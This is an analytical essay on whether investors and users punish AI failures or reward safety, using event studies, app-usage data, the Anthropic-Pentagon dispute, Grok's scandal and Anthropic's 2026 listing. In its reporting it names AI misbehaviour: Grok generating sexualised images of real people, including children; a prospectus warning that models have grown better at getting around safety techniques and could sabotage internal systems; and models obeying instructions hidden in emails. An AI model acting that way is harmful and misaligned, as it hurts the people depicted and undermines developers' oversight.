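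With only five cases, one extreme result can dominate the average. Suppose the five CARs were −85%, −10%, −5%, −5% and 0%. The average would be −21%, although four of the companies lost 10% or less. The standard error would be 16 percentage points, which gives a test statistic of −1.3. With so few cases, the statistic has to reach about ±2.8 to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual ±1.96. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 66% to a gain of 24%.

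Banks' shares can also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. First Republic, a Californian bank, lost about 60% of its market value on 13 March 2023 because investors feared that its depositors would withdraw their money. The S&P 500 hardly moved that day, so almost the whole fall would count as abnormal under the market model. If one of five AI incidents happened in such a week, a drop of that size could account for more than half of a 21% average loss.

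Durongkadej and colleagues also found that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and less cash coming in than others, so these companies may have been in trouble before their AI failed. The researchers report that shares in the rest of the industry fell 0.13% over three days, which is very little for shares that often move by 1% in a day.

A larger sample is useful only if the events involve AI. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, treated 31 GDPR fines as penalties for unethical AI and argued that some companies consider such fines worth paying. But their list includes British Airways, which was fined after hackers stole customers' data, and H&M, whose managers had kept notes on employees' private lives. Neither case is evidence of how investors react to AI failures.

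### How investors price future failures

Investors may also mark down a company's shares because they expect its AI to cause trouble later. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked for this effect at about 1,800 American companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They left out technology companies, so their results concern businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

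In their model, each company has a level of AI use, z, and a quality of risk management, s, both between 0 and 1. These determine how likely a serious failure is and how much it costs:

chance of failure = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

average loss = ξ₀ + ν × (1 − s)

The numbers p₀ and ξ₀ are the chance and the loss at a perfectly managed company, while η and ν measure how much worse bad management makes them. Investors subtract the expected loss from the company's profit. They also require a higher return, because they dislike shares that may suddenly collapse:

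value = (profit − chance × loss) ÷ (ordinary required return + premium)

premium = μ × chance × loss²

The number μ measures how strongly investors dislike this risk. In an invented example, three companies use AI as much as possible (z = 1). Each would make $100 million a year without failures, and the ordinary required return is 5%. The other values are p₀ = 1%, η = 8%, ξ₀ = $20 million, ν = $40 million, and μ = 0.00001 when losses are measured in millions of dollars.

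| | Poor management (s = 0) | Average (s = 0.5) | Excellent (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in a year | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Average loss | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss a year | $5.4 million | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Premium | 0.32% | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Value of the company | $1,777 million | $1,957 million | $1,994 million |

Going from poor to average management adds $180 million to the company's value, but going from average to excellent adds only $37 million. If ChatGPT's release made investors raise their estimates of η and ν, the worst-managed companies that used a lot of AI should have lost the most.

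Ceccarelli and Wang measured risk management with ESG ratings from October 2022. The ratings were somewhat informative, since better-rated companies had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches over the next two years. The researchers measured a company's exposure to AI by the growth in its share of workers with AI skills, how many of its employees' tasks generative AI could affect, and how much data it held. They counted the roughly 17% of companies that were above the median on all three as highly exposed.

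From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, companies in the lowest-rated fifth returned 2.3 percentage points less than those in the middle fifth, after adjustments for industry, size, debt and other characteristics. The penalty was concentrated in highly exposed companies, where a low rating was associated with an additional loss of 4.8 points. The social grade accounted for the pattern, and the scores for privacy and data security were most clearly related to returns. Companies in the top fifth did not do significantly better than those in the middle, so investors seem to have penalized poor risk management without rewarding excellence.

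Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for badly rated companies any more than for others. But options that protect against a share-price collapse became relatively more expensive for the badly rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to require a higher return for the risk of an AI failure. Shen (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that uncertainty about AI regulation raises the return investors require.

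The main weakness is timing. The relation between ratings and returns was small and insignificant over the three days around the release, and became significant at the 5% level only when the window extended to five days afterwards. Investors may have needed time to understand ChatGPT. But the head of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gave a speech on the day of the release that sent the S&P 500 up 3%, and new inflation figures and an interest-rate decision followed within two weeks. Badly rated companies may be more sensitive to interest rates in ways the adjustments missed. Unlike the average loss from cyber incidents, the result remained significant in a test that allows for returns that move together.

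Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar but smaller pattern when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They interpret the dismissal as news about AI safety. But most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, so investors may instead have worried that the company would collapse and leave its corporate customers without a supplier.

Over the next two years, the badly rated companies did better. Among highly exposed companies, buying the lowest-rated fifth in January 2023 and betting against the highest-rated fifth returned about 55% by the end of 2024. The same strategy returned 16% among less exposed companies. The gain among highly exposed companies is much too large to be a reward for bearing the risk of an AI failure, which is how Ceccarelli and Wang interpret it. The strategy's alpha was about 0.08% a day, or 20% a year. For buyers to earn an extra 20% a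 year for two years, the price would first have to fall by about 30%, and the event study found no fall close to that size. Most of the gain probably came from luck, or from relief that the failures investors feared did not happen. The researchers warn against relying on the size of the gain, because the strategy used a small group of companies.

### Google's Bard error

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

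If Alphabet usually moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, the abnormal return was about −6.4%, or nearly $90 billion. That is far too large to be chance, but the mistake was not the only news. On 7 February Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google held its own event in Paris on 8 February, and gave no date for Bard's public release. The choice of days also matters a good deal:

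| Days in February 2023 | Alphabet | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 only | −7.7% | −1.1% |
| 7 and 8 | −3.4% | +0.2% |
| 7 to 9 | −7.7% | −0.7% |

Alphabet had risen 4.6% on 7 February, so part of the next day's fall only reversed that gain.

After Bard's mistake, investors had reason to worry about Google's search engine, which brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue. If they valued the search business at $1 trillion, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of losing it to Microsoft would explain a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. They had no lawsuits or fines to fear, because the mistake harmed nobody and Bard was not yet open to the public.

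Microsoft's experience supports this explanation. Within a week of the Bing presentation, the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that it too contained mistakes, including misstated figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap. Microsoft's shares hardly moved. If investors had been punishing inaccurate AI as such, Microsoft should have lost value as well. But it had only a small share of the search market, so it had little to lose and a lot to gain.

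Alphabet's recovery also followed news about its products. The shares were back at their 7 February price by early April, and rose about 8% over two days in May when Google presented new AI features for its search engine. They ended the year about 30% higher than before the mistake, while the S&P 500 rose about 15%.

More recent research confirms that news about what AI can do moves share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers model releases by five leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the days after a release, companies whose shares usually rise with AI stocks outperformed others by 1.7%. After adjustment for other risks, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Such news can also lower share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of news about AI agents in February 2026, which found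 the sharpest falls at companies whose revenue the technology threatened most.

Investors therefore seem to have sold Google's shares mainly because its AI looked weak. Google's carelessness may also have worried them, since a company that doesn't check its own advertisement may not check its product either. But the fall in the share price gave Google little reason to slow down, and it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than six weeks later.

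## ChatGPT's Pentagon contract and Grok's sexualised images in early 2026

Investors could sell Alphabet's shares within hours of Bard's mistake. In early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had no publicly traded shares, so the evidence on two controversies involving them comes mainly from estimates of how many people used their apps. In January Grok produced vast numbers of sexualised images of real people. At the end of February OpenAI agreed to do military work just after Anthropic had lost such work by insisting on limits, and some people deleted ChatGPT in protest.

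### How Anthropic lost its Pentagon work

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision to do so. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

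On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that these concerns were understandable but that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would name it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or it might declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

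Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred companies that supply the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified military work. The Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", and apologised after it leaked. OpenAI had to amend the agreement within days. Sam Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

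### Uninstalls up 295%

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the days around the announcement. The figures in the table are for the United States and show the change from the day before.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
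| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days. The app reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

A 295% rise means nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost. Suppose an app has 100 million users and 50,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise brings that number to 197,500, and the extra 147,500 are 0.15% of all users. If only 5,000 people delete the app on an ordinary day, the same rise adds 14,750 deletions, or 0.015% of users.

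Sensor Tower's average for daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March was three times the earlier level. At that rate, the app in the example with 50,000 daily uninstalls would lose an extra 400,000 users over four days, or 0.4% of its total. If a quarter of those users moved to a rival one-sixtieth the size, the rival would grow by 6%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's at the time, according to Lee, so a very small loss for OpenAI could be a noticeable gain for Anthropic.

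ChatGPT's one-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose another 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000. These figures imply about 50 one-star reviews on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday. The 775% rise was therefore an increase of fewer than 400 reviews for an app with hundreds of millions of users.

Comparisons with the day before can also mislead because many people use chatbots for work or study and stop at the weekend. ChatGPT's American audience fell sharply on Saturday and Sunday, but it was only 2% smaller than the week before. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday than on the previous Monday, 23 February, while visits to Claude's rose 6%, so the weekend probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two sites.

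Some people evidently switched to paid Claude subscriptions. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, or 60% over the two days. But Anthropic had also just made it easier to import saved information from other chatbots, and Claude was already gaining popularity before the dispute reached its climax. It ranked 124th in Apple's app store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February. Early in February, Anthropic had run a Super Bowl advertisement mocking advertisements in chatbots, which OpenAI was about to introduce.

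### Users and subscribers three months later

ChatGPT went on growing. In June, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that no other app had reached a billion monthly users so quickly. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates for the end of May:

| | Monthly users | Market share |
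|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | more than 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |

Claude's audience was now more than a fifth the size of ChatGPT's, compared with one-sixtieth in early March. This probably overstates its growth, because the March comparison covered mobile users and the later one may include website users. Even so, the gap seems to have narrowed a good deal.

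ChatGPT's market share could have fallen without people abandoning it. In each row, dividing the number of users by the market share gives about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower added up the users of every assistant and counted a person who used two of them twice. If so, ChatGPT's share would fall when one of its users started using Claude as well. ChatGPT held more than half of the market only until January, so its share may have dropped below 50% before OpenAI signed the Pentagon agreement.

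The whole market was growing fast. Sensor Tower (2026) expected people to spend more than twice as much time in generative AI apps as a year earlier. As with Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, a small, lasting loss of users would therefore not show in the totals, even though 1% of ChatGPT's users would be 11 million people.

Figures on paying subscribers are scarcer. *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 13% of Claude's users had a paid plan, the highest rate in the industry. If that rate applied to all 245 million users, Claude would have about 32 million subscribers. At $20 a month each, they would pay nearly $640 million, not far short of the $700 million a month that Sensor Tower expected people to spend in all AI apps. Some subscribers pay on the web rather than in an app, but the 13% more likely applies only to the United States,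 since the same passage discusses that country. There is no matching figure from before the dispute, so we can't tell how many of the subscribers came because of it.

### What the refusal cost

The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year, which is what about 417,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. If that meant seven million new users, 6% of them would have to subscribe and stay for a year to replace the contract's revenue. The share needed is actually higher, because some of them would have joined anyway and Anthropic has to pay for the computing they use. But the new subscribers could plausibly have covered the loss of this one contract.

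The wider ban put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Replacing even $2 billion would take more than eight million subscribers, which is more than the total number of people who signed up that week.

Companies began to react within days. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, said it would follow the government's direction and look for other suppliers. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

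These customers were afraid of losing government business themselves, and did not necessarily think less of Claude or of Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic tried to reassure them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

One fund manager with a stake in Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's work was "really just one contract", while Patrick Hable, another investor, expected the dispute to be a "net positive" because it had won the company supporters. As investors, both had reason to hope the dispute would do Anthropic little harm, and neither could yet know how far the ban would reach.

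Anthropic also had technology the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it for defensive work. Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos around that time. A less capable developer that had refused the same demand might not have been given a second chance.

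### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The outcomes so far conflict.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. On 27 August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier.

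In April, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the military's needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

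Both rulings were still in force in the autumn, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of the work covered by the designation the Washington court had upheld. The ban on Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and defence contractors stayed blocked. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive before.

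The government argued in California that the measures could not have harmed Anthropic much, since its valuation had gone up. Lin answered that the increase reflected the suspension of the measures. Anthropic's financial results after March are therefore a poor guide to what its refusal would have cost without a court's protection, and they can't show that customers made up for the full ban.

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In October, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

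Under the majority's reasoning, a public limit on military use of a model can count as evidence that its supplier is unreliable. Other developers considering such a limit must now account for the risk of losing many customers besides the government.

### Safety, politics or publicity

Some of Claude's new users probably rewarded what they saw as responsible conduct. A refusal is easy to understand, unlike a technical safety test, and Anthropic visibly gave up money by refusing. The limit on surveillance also stood to benefit American users, who might otherwise have been watched. For most of them, though, the harm from autonomous weapons would fall on strangers, and the British financial cases gave little reason to expect customers or investors to care about harm to strangers.

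But if users had chosen an assistant by its military limits alone, Anthropic and OpenAI should have fared similarly, since OpenAI announced similar limits. OpenAI's agreement may have been weaker in practice, as Amodei claimed, but few users could have read the contracts. Gemini is an even better test because Google had supplied it to the Pentagon's own AI platform since December 2025, so people leaving ChatGPT over military work as such had no good reason to choose it. Yet Gemini's American downloads rose 9% a day on 27 and 28 February, compared with an average of 2% over the previous month.

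Politics clearly mattered to some people. Users who called for a boycott of ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company, which Americans who disliked him could have seen as a reason to choose Anthropic, whatever they thought about AI safety. Comparing downloads in Democratic and Republican areas would help to test this, but Lee gives only national totals.

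Claude also became the most popular AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Foreign users gained nothing from a promise not to spy on Americans, so many of them were probably responding to Anthropic's defiance or to the news coverage. Even ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday, when the dispute was already on front pages and OpenAI had not yet announced its agreement. But publicity can't explain why ChatGPT's downloads then fell, because OpenAI received plenty of it on Saturday.

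Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, doubted that Anthropic deserved the credit. She told the Associated Press that the company had done more than any other to exaggerate what the technology could do, and only now admitted that it was too unreliable for weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported her criticism alongside Claude's record downloads. A safety reputation can improve greatly in a week without any change to the model or the tests behind it.

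At most, the evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's public refusal, in a conflict with an unpopular opponent, quickly brought it many users. It doesn't establish that the same people would have noticed if Anthropic had spent the $200 million on testing its models.

### Grok's images of real people

The Grok scandal is a useful comparison because the harm was more direct and no government contract was at stake for the users. In late December 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI owns, began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly, including some of children.

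The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images in that sample, but even half the estimated 23,000 would have been a serious failure.

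| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | The altered photographs start to spread on X |
| 6 January 2026 | xAI announces that it has raised $20 billion |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X promises to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes |
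| 16 January | Tesla agrees to invest about $2 billion in xAI |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 2 February | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announces that it has acquired xAI |
| 3 February | French authorities search X's offices in Paris |
| June | SpaceX lists its shares on the stock market |

People in the pictures who had never subscribed to Grok had no subscription to cancel. They could leave X or sue, and at least one woman sued in January. The users who had requested the pictures were getting what they wanted. When X limited the tools to paying subscribers, it gave some of those users a reason to pay, and the British government objected that X had turned unlawful images into a premium service.

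Demand for the Grok app did not visibly fall. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated in early January that its daily downloads had risen by about half since the 2nd. As with Claude, the percentage doesn't show how many more people downloaded the app or how many kept using it. Some may have wanted to make sexualised images, while others may have first heard of Grok in the news. The estimate also leaves out the many people who use Grok inside X.

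The Grok image scandal did not bring Claude a noticeable number of new users either. On 28 January, a month after the images began to spread, Claude ranked 124th in the American app store. It reached first place a month later, after Anthropic's conflict with the US president. This evidence is only suggestive, because Grok had few users to lose and those who left may have preferred other apps. Grok had less than 5% of the market at the end of May, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), but without a comparable figure for December we can't tell whether its share had shrunk.

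Officials responded more firmly than customers, but some acted against Grok while others supported it. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then restored access within about three weeks after xAI promised changes. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's AI platform. Six weeks later he punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its model. Government customers can therefore reward a developer with a worse safety reputation if it accepts their terms.

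### Whether xAI's investors lost anything

The order of events makes the financing a poor test of investors' reactions. The terms of xAI's January funding, at a valuation of about $230 billion, were reported in November, before the scandal. The investors could perhaps have withdrawn during the first week of January, but the largest investigations had not yet begun. OpenAI likewise announced a $110 billion round on 27 February, before the boycott of ChatGPT.

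Tesla invested after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, on the same terms as earlier investors, so it evidently got no discount for the scandal. But because Musk ran both companies, Tesla's decision is weak evidence of what an independent investor would have paid.

The merger has the same weakness as evidence. It valued xAI at $250 billion, about 9% more than the funding round, and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Without the pictures, the two companies might have valued xAI at $260 billion, or they might have agreed on the same price. Musk controlled both, so the price is not good evidence that investors had forgiven xAI.

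Fines were unlikely to make much difference to this. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission up to 6%. If the revenue subject to both fines were $4 billion a year, they could total at most $640 million, or about 3% of what xAI had just raised. An order to switch off a popular feature could cost more, but X had already promised to restrict this one.

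By the time SpaceX listed its shares in June, investors had known about the scandal for five months, so the offer price would already have reflected any lasting damage, along with their opinion of the rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. At the merger, xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined company's value. A scandal that permanently reduced xAI's value by 5% would have cost its owners $12.5 billion, but that is only 1% of the combined value, less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

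## Anthropic's sales, stock market listing and training delay

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic sells little besides its AI, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. People who claim that careful AI developers do better usually have Anthropic in mind. Its sales have grown extremely fast, but many customers had reasons other than safety to buy Claude.

### What corporate customers pay for

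Amodei told Fortune that businesses value trust, and they have good reason to. A bank that lets Claude handle customers' accounts has to be confident that it won't leak their details or obey a fraudster's instructions hidden in an email. Anthropic's work to make Claude harder to manipulate helps with both. But Anthropic also spends money to protect people who will never be its customers, for example by stopping Claude from helping to make biological weapons. A bank gains very little from that, except perhaps some reassurance about the kind of company it is dealing with.

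Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated digest of press reports. About 48% of that revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. A company that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill without vetting a new supplier, so convenience probably explains some of the growth. All three have also invested in Anthropic, so they have a reason to recommend Claude even though they compete with it.

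Menlo Ventures, another investor in Anthropic, has published the best-known surveys of why companies choose a model. In 2024 it surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. As reasons for changing models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Even if all 600 answered this question, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. "Security and safety" also includes keeping the buyer's data private, which is different from preventing harm to other people.

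Menlo's mid-2025 survey suggested more clearly that buyers choose on performance. Only 11% of respondents had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo put Claude's share of the market for writing code at 42%, twice OpenAI's, compared with 32% of corporate use overall. Claude's share was therefore higher in the task it performed best. If trust were the main attraction, we would expect its lead to be largest in industries such as banking and health care, where a mistake or a leak is especially expensive. Sales figures by industry would test this much better than asking buyers for their reasons.

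### The slower third quarter

The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of the two explanations, because Claude's models disappointed some users while Anthropic's safety reputation changed much less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the quarter, 45% more than in the second quarter. The other figures in the table follow from these numbers and the first-half total.

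| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | – | – |
| Second | about $11.6 billion | $6.9 billion | 146% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $5.2 billion | 45% |

Growth of 146% in three months could not have lasted long, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants developers to take the dangers of AI more seriously, thinks this was mainly because Claude had lost ground to other models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is weak in the summer.

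The Pentagon dispute is unlikely to explain the slowdown. A judge ruled in Anthropic's favour in late August, and the ruling against it came only five days before the quarter ended. If customers had bought Claude mainly because they trusted Anthropic, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. The slowdown fits better with customers choosing whichever model works best.

That is only one quarter, though, and sales that grow 45% a quarter more than quadruple in a year. Trust may have kept some customers from leaving when competitors had better models. Long contracts and the difficulty of switching would have the same effect, so the revenue figures can't show how much trust contributed.

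One of the complaints suggests that safety measures may even have reduced sales. Mowshowitz writes that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had "data retention issues", which Anthropic discussed in its prospectus. Developers often keep records of conversations to detect misuse, but law firms and banks often refuse to let suppliers keep confidential material. If Anthropic kept the data to detect misuse, it lost some business because of that precaution.

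### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's identity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

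Ordinary shareholders have little power over how the directors strike this balance. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety can sell their shares, which could lower the price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares. But they can't replace the board. Anthropic is therefore freer than most companies to take precautions that lose money, so its precautions are not evidence that safety pays.

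Anthropic also listed safety among the risks to its business. These risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan. Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or give up purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. It could therefore lose revenue because it insisted on limits.

Anthropic also warned about what could happen if its precautions failed. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, so a model with harmful tendencies could damage the company's own systems. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it might become less able to measure how safe they are. It also said a catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

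Companies write such warnings defensively, so a prospectus is a poor guide to how likely or costly these risks are. But a company that wants to sell shares also has an incentive to describe its principles as an advantage.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He inferred that it would slow the development of its most capable models only if the rest of the industry did too. He also concluded that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Many safety researchers consider such self-improvement the most dangerous thing a developer can attempt.

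### A dropped pledge and a critical statement

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if competitors kept training. In the same week, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands, and Claude's downloads then doubled in two days. The new users either had not heard about the dropped promise or cared more about the refusal.

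On 18 November, critics who follow AI policy closely called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

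In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

The statement is a judgement by outsiders, not the result of an inspection. Some signers want AI to develop faster, so the signers are unlikely to have all had the same complaint. A company can also be more careful than its competitors and still be unsafe, so the critics and Anthropic's admirers could both be right. Either way, customers who chose Claude because they thought it was safe were rewarding a reputation for safety that they could not check.

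### The largest share sale on record

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on the day the statement appeared, above the expected range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, which grew to $93.5 billion when the banks handling it used their option to buy more shares. A private sale at the same time brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

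Any buyers the statement put off were too few to prevent a record. The record is still weak evidence that investors were indifferent to the criticism, because they had presumably placed most of their orders before the statement came out and had known about the dropped promise for nine months. Nobody knows what price Anthropic would have got without the critics.

The size of the sale is no better as evidence that investors reward safety, because within half a year they paid record sums both to a developer that people thought careful and to one with a much worse safety reputation. The previous record holder was SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in June, five months after Grok produced its sexualised images. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access, so the comparison is loose.

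Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell that day for the fifth session in a row, as investors prepared for higher interest rates. The next day, shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell more than 13%.

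By 24 November Anthropic was trading below its offer price. Its market value briefly dropped to $999.5 billion, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) found no clear reason for the fall.

### The training delay as an event study

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

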